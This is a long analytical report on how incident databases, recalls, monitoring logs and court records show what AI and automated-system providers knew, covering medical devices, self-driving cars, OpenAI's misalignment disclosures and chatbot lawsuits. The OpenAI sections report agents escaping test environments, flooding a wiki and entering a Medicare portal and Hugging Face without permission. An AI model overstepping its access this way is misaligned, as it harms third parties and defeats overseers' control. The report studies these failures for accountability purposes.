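The first row makes the chatbots look equally safe. The third makes A look ten times as dangerous, which is right if users of both are equally likely to complain about a dangerous answer. But if A's complaints button is prominent and B's is hidden, people might report a tenth of A's dangerous answers and only a hundredth of B's, in which case the two are equally dangerous. A court therefore needs to know the number of conversations, which the provider can usually count, and the rough share of dangerous answers that goes unreported. That share is harder to estimate, and the best method is to review a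 random sample of conversations and compare the result with the complaints.

Comparisons over time have the same problem, since reports can also rise because the chatbot gains users or a newspaper story prompts people to complain.

### A study of 480 incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database to examine whether companies monitor their systems. They started with 1,365 records and kept the 1,123 that dated from 2020 to 2026 and concerned the governance of AI in use. They then removed cases of malicious misuse and pure misinformation, leaving 568. Two more rounds of manual review removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other cases, leaving 480.

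Software then searched the reports for keywords and checked each incident against nine provisions of the EU AI Act, the GDPR and the NIST framework. Words such as "recall" or "shutdown" counted as evidence that a company had withdrawn its system. The possible grades were compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant and insufficient evidence. Mumtaz and colleagues leave it to future research to compare these grades with experts' judgements.

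Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires in 77.1% of 480 incidents. Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456. Of the incidents that companies detected themselves, 87.5% counted as at least partially compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that internal monitoring may do more for accountability than any other single step.

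Much of that gap comes from the scoring. To grade compliance with Article 72, the software searched for monitoring keywords and checked how the incident was discovered. A company that found its own problem therefore earned credit for monitoring, so the finding that such companies monitored more is partly circular. The gap is statistically significant, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out this circularity. The comparison based on the NIST framework is less circular because its published scoring rules don't mention the detection method, and the gap there is much smaller, 95.8% against 58.1%.

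Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses. Companies that monitor may be better run in general, and problems that a company finds and fixes quietly seldom reach a public database. The second weakness could have a large effect. If companies found 2,400 faults and outsiders found another 456, companies would have found 84% of the total. But if only 1% of the faults found by companies became public, along with all of those found by outsiders, the database would contain 24 and 456 respectively, and companies would appear to have found only 5%.

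The study also counts monitoring as absent when it finds no evidence of it. It found positive evidence of continuous monitoring in 9.4% of incidents, and one table lists such monitoring as "absent" in the other 90.6%. That figure apparently includes about 65 incidents that the researchers had graded as having too little evidence to judge under Article 72. Reporters writing about a faulty hiring tool rarely ask whether its maker ran weekly tests for drift. None of these companies can have broken Article 72 anyway, because the study came out in May 2026 and, even on the most literal reading of the Act, the article applies only from August.

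The study establishes that published accounts of AI failures hardly ever describe the provider's monitoring, so a claimant who wants to know what the provider monitored will have to ask for its internal records.

### Reports on medical AI

Incident reporting has a longer history for regulated products. American manufacturers have to tell the FDA about any death or serious injury that their medical devices may have caused, and about any malfunction that would probably cause one if it happened again. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

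Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and an app that reads blood sugar, account for 594 (63%) of the reports. The article also states that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, which is hard to reconcile with its breakdown, where the four largest product types account for 82%. On either figure, most of the AI devices have no reports.

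Babic and colleagues point out that nobody knows how often people use each device, and that the two manufacturers may simply be more diligent about reporting. The reports therefore don't show that the two products are dangerous and the rest safe. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives a recent total of approved products in its title, but that total doesn't show how much each product is used, since a program that one clinic has tried counts the same as one that reads a million scans a year.

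None of the 943 reports included the location of the event. The event date was missing from 32%, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and 73% omitted whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43%. Location matters for AI because a system that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients. Without an event date, it is hard to work out which version of the software was running. The date matters less for proving that the manufacturer had notice, which depends on when it received the complaint.

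The database lists two deaths, both among users of the blood-sugar app. In each case a relative called to report the death, and the report gives no reason to think the app was involved. An expert who told a jury that the app had "two reported deaths" would badly mislead them, even though the statement is accurate. The database is also likely to miss real problems, because the form is designed for reporting malfunctions. Software that has become less accurate through drift has not obviously malfunctioned, and the doctors using it may have nothing specific to report.

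The reporting duty covers only products that the FDA regulates as devices. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on software that supports doctors' decisions and on general wellness products, widening the range of software it does not regulate. A future drop in reports about such software could therefore mean only that fewer manufacturers have to file them.

### Recalls of medical AI

An FDA recall can be a correction, such as a software update, or the removal of a product. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the agency's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices, counting each pairing of a device and a recall number separately. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of them.

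Of the 182 recalls, 43.4% came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share for all devices that use the FDA's usual clearance route. The 43.4% is a share of recalls, and only 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled, after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Alternatively, large companies may find more faults because they sell more units and have more staff checking them. The study has no data on device use that could distinguish between the two explanations.

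Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found recalls for 43 of 903 devices, typically about 15 months after authorisation. They used the same FDA list as Lee and colleagues, with a cut-off only three months earlier, but counted 17 fewer recalled devices, so the results of matching recalls to products evidently depend on the method. Recalls affected 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The evidence was weaker in the full statistical model, where devices whose records didn't show whether such a study existed had an estimated 1.39 times the recall risk of those with a study. The plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

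Their most useful result for a court is that 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice in any of 18 European countries. The search relied on product names, so it may have missed some reports or notices. Still, a manufacturer cannot treat an empty record as proof that its device was safe, because about half of the devices that were later recalled had an empty record. Eight of the 16 devices with entries in both MAUDE and the European notices were recalled. Having both entries may be a weaker warning sign than that rate suggests, because a European safety notice announces a manufacturer's corrective action, so the notice and the recall may record the same decision.

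### Crash reports and vehicle recalls

Cars with automated driving are the best example of reports leading to repairs. Since June 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on shortly before the impact.

NHTSA published its first data on crashes involving driver assistance in June 2022. Of the 392 crashes, 273 involved Teslas and 90 involved Hondas. About 830,000 Teslas had such a system, compared with about six million Hondas by Honda's own count, so Tesla's rate per car was about 22 times Honda's. But crashes per car is a poor measure, because some drivers use the system every day and others never do. Teslas also send crash data to the company automatically, whereas Honda relied largely on customers' reports. A company with better monitoring will look worse in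 these counts, and NHTSA warned readers not to use them to rank manufacturers.

Even Tesla's data had large gaps. In April 2024 NHTSA reported that Tesla mostly learned of crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and that airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that police record.

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle was towed. If reports fell after that date, the rule change would be the first explanation to check.

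Fleet data can reveal a fault after very few incidents. In December 2023, two driverless Waymo taxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle. Two such crashes might have been a coincidence if humans had been driving, but every Waymo ran the same software, so the crashes pointed to an error that any of the company's cars could repeat. Waymo recalled the software in 444 vehicles in February 2024. Similarly, if two patients get the same dangerous answer from the same version of a chatbot, the matching answers are good evidence of a shared fault, although they are little help in estimating how often the fault appears.

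A recall may not fix the problem. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on whether drivers were paying attention while using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing. Records kept by outsiders can also help show whether a fix worked. In autumn 2025 cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses. The school district counted 19 cases, some after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars that December.

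An American car maker that files a recall must include a chronology of the events that led to it. This may be more useful to a claimant than the recall itself, because it can show how many complaints the company had received, and when, before it decided to act. The reliability of such documents depends on the company that writes them. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023, Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and admitted filing a false report.

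Waymo also publishes how many miles its cars have driven without a human at the wheel, which had reached 127 million by September 2025. Outsiders can therefore calculate crashes per mile and debate how to compare that rate with human drivers' rate. A chatbot provider could similarly publish the number of conversations about medicines.

### OpenAI's published incidents

No regulator collects comparable reports on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, such as searching websites. Much of the public information comes from OpenAI, which began publishing such cases regularly only after a series of embarrassments.

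In early September 2026, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised rules for disclosing such episodes.

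OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, together with six reports. Misalignment here means that a model ignores instructions or does things its developer did not authorise. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe the procedure in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer. An employee who thinks a case should be made public but is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

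The slowest track therefore covers the cases in which an outsider is most likely to have been harmed. Some delay is reasonable because publishing the details of a security hole before its owner has closed it would invite others to exploit it. But OpenAI could warn the affected organisation privately long before it publishes anything. The framework is voluntary, so missing its deadlines breaks no law, though a claimant could still cite them.

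By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most dated from May or June and that the company had discovered or disclosed them months later. The four newest cases all happened in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. It rated two of the four critical. Many of the 19 arose while OpenAI was training or testing models, so they are not evidence of how often its released products misbehave.

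Forlini dates the earliest incident to January, whereas Fried and Sabin date it to the previous October. Fried and Sabin also mention two occasions when models uploaded files to public websites, one in October and one in January. If OpenAI published both uploads as one case, that would explain the difference, and it would also mean that the 19 cases cover more than 19 events.

TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of activity by its agents by 26 September. Some of these organisations may not have been broken into, because OpenAI also sent notices when it could not tell whether the information its agents had reached was meant to be public. OpenAI identified the cases by searching about 50 petabytes of old records, which cost more than $500,000 a day. AI systems picked out possible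 cases, and human investigators then examined them.

The search shows that OpenAI already had the evidence but had not looked at it. In a negligence claim, the injured party would argue that if OpenAI could search its records in August, it could have done so in June. OpenAI could reply that such an expensive search was reasonable only after the Hugging Face break-in had revealed the danger. That reply is weaker if OpenAI had earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

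### The Medicare portal breach

One of these incidents has an unusually complete public timeline. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It retrieved both public and non-public files. In November the Australian government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on those documents.

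| Date (2026) | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach | 92 |
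| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

For the first 54 days, OpenAI failed to detect what its agent was doing, and Services Australia failed to detect that someone had entered its portal. The next 29 days are harder for OpenAI to defend, because by then it had notice. It may have needed some of that time to work out what the agent had done, but a short warning would have let the agency fix the vulnerability while the investigation continued.

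OpenAI then sent its message to Services Australia's address for public tips, where it remained for almost 36 hours. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox. The agency was also slow, since nine days passed between the email and the day the prime minister's office heard of it. If someone else had used the same weakness on 13 September, a court might well have divided the blame.

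Nobody has found evidence that the agent saw personal information, so patients who claimed compensation would probably fail because they could not show damage. The agency might be able to claim the cost of its investigation, depending on how Australian law treats such losses. In such a dispute, the timeline would be strong evidence of what OpenAI knew and when, but it would not show how often OpenAI's agents enter systems without permission.

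### California's first figures

California's SB 53 has required reports of critical safety incidents since January 2026, but the state has no figures to publish yet. Its Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary starting on 1 January 2027.

The summary will probably be of limited use in court. The law requires the office to combine the reports and remove identifying details, so readers will not learn which company reported what. The definitions are also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which would exclude the Medicare breach unless another part of the definition covered it. The summary could therefore show a total of zero even if something had gone wrong. Members of the public can also submit reports, and it would help if the summary listed theirs separately.

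### Earlier reports in the ibuprofen case

Suppose twelve other people had reported to a public database, before the patient's injury on day 150, that the same health chatbot gave them dangerous advice about painkillers. His lawyer would first try to prove that the provider had seen these reports or ought to have. If the database forwards complaints to providers, its delivery records will settle this. Otherwise, the two sides will dispute whether the provider should have been checking the database. As with a critical audit, the reports can prove that the provider had notice of the danger even if some of them are wrong.

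Proving a pattern is harder, because the California court's approach in *Ault* requires the earlier events to resemble the patient's. A report that the chatbot recommended ibuprofen to someone on a blood thinner would help him, but a report that it misjudged a dose of paracetamol might not. Reports that include the conversation, its date and the version number are far more useful than a one-line complaint, because an expert can use them to run a replay test on each conversation and find out whether the same fault produced all twelve answers.

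Twelve reports among millions of conversations cannot show how common the problem is, and the provider will object that they prove nothing about risk. But the provider has the data that would settle the question, so the patient should ask the court to order it to disclose how many conversations about painkillers took place in the same period, the complaints it received, and the results of any random sampling. If the provider never counted the conversations, it can hardly use the lack of a total to argue that the danger was small.

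Incident reports do not prove causation, however many there are. In the earlier example of a million patients on blood thinners, about 1,000 would have had a serious bleed without the app, so a dozen reports of bleeding "after using the app" could all come from that group. Manufacturers report events before they know the cause, and under FDA rules, filing a report is not an admission that the device caused the event.

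## What monitoring records have done in court cases and investigations

Each side in a lawsuit can challenge the other's records, whereas nobody cross-examines the person who wrote an incident report. Few disputes about AI systems have reached trial. Most are still allegations, which are one side's account of what happened. A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim has normally decided only that the alleged facts, if true, would justify a remedy. A settlement ends a case, usually without any finding about who was right.

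| Case | Record at issue | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Raine v. OpenAI | Self-harm scores for a teenager's messages | Allegations and answer |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A teenager's chats | Ruling that the claims could proceed, then settlement |
| Tumbler Ridge suits against OpenAI | A flagged account and the staff's review of it | Allegations, and a ruling on secrecy |
| Benavides v. Tesla | Data from a car's computer | Jury verdict |
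| Mobley v. Workday | Rejection rates and bias tests | Preliminary approval of a group claim |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | Millions of users' conversations | Rulings on keeping and disclosing logs |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Safety incidents and safeguards | Subpoenas |

### The flags on Adam Raine's messages

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC filed two months later, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. It also alleges that ChatGPT never ended a conversation with Adam, although it automatically refused requests for copyrighted books. The parents use the flags as evidence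 that OpenAI had notice of the danger. They cite the copyright refusals as evidence that it could have built a stronger safeguard.

The software gave only 181 of the 377 flagged messages a score above 50%, and only 23 a score above 90%. Reviewers with thousands of flags to read might reasonably have left one of the weaker ones for later, but leaving hundreds from the same account is harder to excuse. A novelist's account could also produce hundreds of flags, but a reviewer who opened this one would have found a boy who had given his age and uploaded photographs of his injuries.

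What the scores prove also depends on how the lawyers obtained them. The lawyers present the scores as what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time, but they also cite the Moderation API, a public tool that lets any programmer have OpenAI's software score a text or picture. The family found Adam's chats on his devices. If the lawyers ran those chats through the tool after his death, the scores show what OpenAI could have detected, which supports a claim that it should have known. They would not prove that OpenAI's systems had recorded a warning while Adam was alive. OpenAI's internal logs would show whether they had, and the family can ask for those logs in discovery.

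According to the complaint, the last photograph Adam uploaded showed a noose, and OpenAI's system scored it 0% for self-harm. The score helps OpenAI on whether it had notice of the danger, because the picture would not have triggered an alert that night. But it also supports the claim that the product was defective, since a good safeguard would have flagged the picture.

The parents also rely on a test that OpenAI published after Adam's death. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, had a perfect score for handling single requests for self-harm instructions, but scored 73.5% in longer conversations. Those conversations may have been harder in other ways, so their length may not explain the whole drop. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. It did not say when it learned this, and the family will want to know if it was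 before April 2025.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's answer that the chatbot directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he first used it. His parents count 1,275 times that ChatGPT mentioned suicide in the same conversations. Jurors could learn little from either total about what the chatbot told him, so they would have to read the exchanges themselves. OpenAI (2025) filed the transcripts under seal, and that December the family chose to keep only part of them secret.

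TechSpot reported that OpenAI also argues Adam misused the product, because the company's terms forbid users to seek advice about self-harm. In California, misuse generally defeats a strict liability claim only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company that scans messages for self-harm has foreseen that some users will write about it.

The amended complaint also alleges that OpenAI twice weakened its rules on suicide, in May 2024 and February 2025, to keep users engaged. A summary for the press, *News Alert* (2025), describes this as a change of legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. The change could affect punitive damages, which a California jury can award only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A claimant suing a company must also tie the misconduct to an officer, director or other senior manager. The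 claimant might be able to do that with a record of who approved the new rules, but not with a flag that no human read. No jury has heard these allegations.

### The Character.AI ruling and settlement

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Character Technologies asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's words were protected speech and that the app was not a product.

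In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She declined to accept the free-speech argument at that stage, but did not reject it outright, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* suggests. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. On that reasoning, a missing or badly designed alarm should count as a defect in the app, because a claimant can criticise it without objecting to any opinion in the chat.

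The defendants told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not publish the terms. Conway's ruling does not bind other judges. Because of the settlement, no appeal court will review that ruling, and no jury will decide whether the company's records showed that it knew of the danger.

### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she had opened another. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged that it considered alerting the police about her but did not.

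The victims' lawyers allege much more. According to Michigan Public (2026), the complaint of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar gravely injured, alleges that an automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", that a safety team reviewed it and urged managers to tell the authorities, and that the company's leaders only closed the account. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports a further allegation from September, that public relations officials overrode the safety team. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province has sued too, also alleging that leaders rejected a recommendation to notify the police.

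After the shooting, OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, but he did not concede that the law had required it to. In a statement carried by Newsday, the company added that it had since strengthened its safeguards.

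In September OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss dozens of these suits so that courts in British Columbia could hear them. It argued that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI could also use these points to contest causation, since they suggest that others might have prevented the attack. The families would have to show that if police had received a report in June 2025, they would probably have stopped the shooting eight months later. Their case is stronger if the second account contained similar conversations nearer the date, because OpenAI could then have reported them closer to the attack.

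The only substantial ruling so far concerns secrecy. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal the chat logs, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She ordered their release on 8 December, except for narrow redactions and the conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it.

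OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts companies from disclosing the contents of users' electronic communications. Email and social media companies regularly use the Act to resist civil subpoenas. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If other judges agree, it will be much easier for people injured by a chatbot user to get that user's chats.

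In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Within days a San Francisco judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before she sued, as soon as it learned of the situation.

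### When a company detects danger and does nothing

Knowing about a danger does not by itself make a company liable for what a user does to someone else. American law generally imposes no duty to control another person's conduct or to warn the victim. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. A student had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. The psychologist's superior then told the clinic to take no further steps, and the student killed the woman.

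*Tarasoff* closely resembles the Tumbler Ridge allegations, but its exception depends on the special relationship between therapist and patient. OpenAI will say that it has no such relationship with hundreds of millions of users. It can also point out that *Tarasoff* concerned an identifiable victim, and a general interest in gun violence may not identify anyone. To get around this, the families can argue that OpenAI took on the task of screening for violence and did it carelessly, although courts usually require that the careless effort increased the danger or that somebody relied on it. They can also argue that ChatGPT itself encouraged or helped the killer, in which case OpenAI was not a bystander. Canadian judges would approach the question differently, which is one reason the dispute over location matters.

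The facts are the opposite in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the claim, saying it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have known in the Tumbler Ridge case without explaining why it banned the account. The obvious next step for the Florida claimant is to request any scores OpenAI's classifiers gave the gunman's messages.

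In *Raine* the injured person was OpenAI's own customer, so the company's duty of care is easier to establish. The records' value as evidence there depends on how far up the company a warning went. A manager's decision to overrule a reviewer could support punitive damages, but a score that nobody read could not. The Tumbler Ridge families allege that a warning reached the company's leaders, so their case is potentially stronger than *Raine* on knowledge, though weaker on duty and causation.

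Sometimes no warning exists, or nobody outside the company can tell whether one does. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate had seen only the parts of his chat history that he had posted online, and complained that OpenAI would not hand over the full history. According to a headline from The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, one of the two suits over the deaths has survived OpenAI's attempt to end it. The claimants can now seek the rest of the record.

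### The coordinated cases and the suits of October 2026

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or gave information about self-harm. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents some of the claimants, reports in its *Case Update* that one San Francisco court now handles pretrial steps for cases from several counties. If the judge orders OpenAI to disclose how it tested GPT-4o, every claimant can benefit, but each must still prove what the chatbot did to a particular person.

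Tech Justice Law and other firms filed four more suits on 14 October. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes three of them. Mathias Habib, 15, killed himself after three months of conversations that allegedly convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works survived, and say months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused their psychosis. Tech Justice Law expects all three suits to join the coordinated proceeding.

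Monitoring will play a different role in the Habib case than in *Raine*. Talk about the meaning of life may never trigger a classifier built to detect self-harm, so OpenAI's logs might contain few flags or none. The family would then have to argue that the safeguard was badly designed, not that OpenAI ignored it. But they may have a stronger argument on causation than the Raines. OpenAI's main answer in *Raine* is that Adam was suicidal long before he used ChatGPT. Mathias's lawyers say he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. Hill and Works can testify about what they themselves believed and did, which parents cannot do for a child who has died.

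In another suit, similar to the ibuprofen example, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures, and that she died as a result, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They say the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence. Epilepsy can kill even people who take their medicine, so the relative risk will probably matter as much as it did for internal bleeding.

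The attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of deceptively advertising its product as safe when it was not. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims. The eight new complaints cite whistleblowers, safeguards that users could easily get around, and OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa adds a claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

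Monitoring records are especially useful for claims like these. A state that sues for deceptive advertising often does not have to prove that the product injured any particular person, so it largely avoids the question of causation, where the private claimants are weakest. It can compare what the company told parents with what its alarms and test results showed on the same date. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning would be relevant to statements the company made after it had the figure, but would not make earlier statements deceptive unless the company already knew something similar. All nine suits are still at the allegation stage.

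### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

The clearest example of a jury seeing a monitoring record comes from a Tesla crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

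The lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family wanted the data the car had recorded around the time of the crash. Tesla said for years that it could not find the key file. The claimants' experts then recovered the file from the car's Autopilot computer with the help of a hacker known online as greentheonly. The computer's records also showed that the car had sent a copy to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla later found that copy on its servers. Its lawyers told the jury that the company had handled the matter clumsily but had not hidden anything.

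The claimants used the data to show that the car had detected the parked vehicle and the end of the road but had not braked or urgently warned McGee. They also argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot operate on that road. Tesla answered that McGee alone was to blame, because he was looking for his phone with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. It also said that no car made in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

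In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensation at $129 million and ordered Tesla to pay its share, about $43 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal, and the federal appeals court could still reverse the verdict or reduce the damages.

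Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can say how much the recovered file contributed. It let the claimants show what Autopilot had detected, where before they could only argue about what it had probably detected. It did not settle causation, since a driver searching the floor for his phone might not have reacted to a warning in time. The missing file may also have made jurors trust the rest of Tesla's account less. Someone suing over a chatbot has no equivalent of the car's computer, because only the provider has the classifier's scores and the reviewer's notes.

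### Bias tests in Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in California in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied, which he cites as a sign that no human had read the application. Workday says that employers make the decisions and that its software compares applicants' qualifications with the job without identifying their race, age or disability.

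Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if, as Mobley alleges, they had delegated part of their hiring decisions to its software. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for a group claim on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over, because their claims shared the question of whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages older people. She did not decide whether it does, and a defendant can ask the court to break up such a group after the evidence has been gathered.

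Statistics will largely determine that answer, and the method can change the result. Suppose two employers use the same software.

| | Older applicants who advance | Younger applicants who advance |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Employer B | 100 of 200 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Both together | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |

Each employer advances older and younger people at the same rate. The combined figures give an impact ratio of 0.43, which looks like severe discrimination, only because more older people applied to the more selective employer. With different numbers, combining the figures could hide real discrimination. Either side could produce an accurate but misleading total, so the court needs results for each employer and type of job.

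A controlled test would be more direct evidence. An expert could take real applications, change only the details that suggest age, such as the year of graduation, and run both versions through the software. A consistent difference in scores would be strong evidence that the software responds to age. If the scores did not change, Workday would have a good defence against that accusation but not against the whole claim, because a rule that looks neutral, such as preferring recent graduates of a training course, can still exclude older people.

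Workday could defend such a rule by showing that it is based on a reasonable factor other than age. Under federal regulations, one relevant consideration is how far the employer assessed the rule's effect on older workers. Earlier bias tests could therefore help the defence even if they found a gap, as long as someone responded to them. Tests that found a gap but led to no change would help Mobley.

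### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The most detailed rulings on chatbot logs come from a copyright case rather than an injury case. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT copies their articles. The publishers feared that users who had obtained articles through ChatGPT would delete the chats. On 13 May 2025, Judge Ona Wang therefore ordered OpenAI to preserve chats, even those that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users, since it normally removes deleted chats within 30 days.

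OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved and those from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. If someone was hurt that summer and deleted the chat, a copy may therefore still exist. Getting it would take another court order, because OpenAI stores these logs separately and limits their use to its legal obligations.

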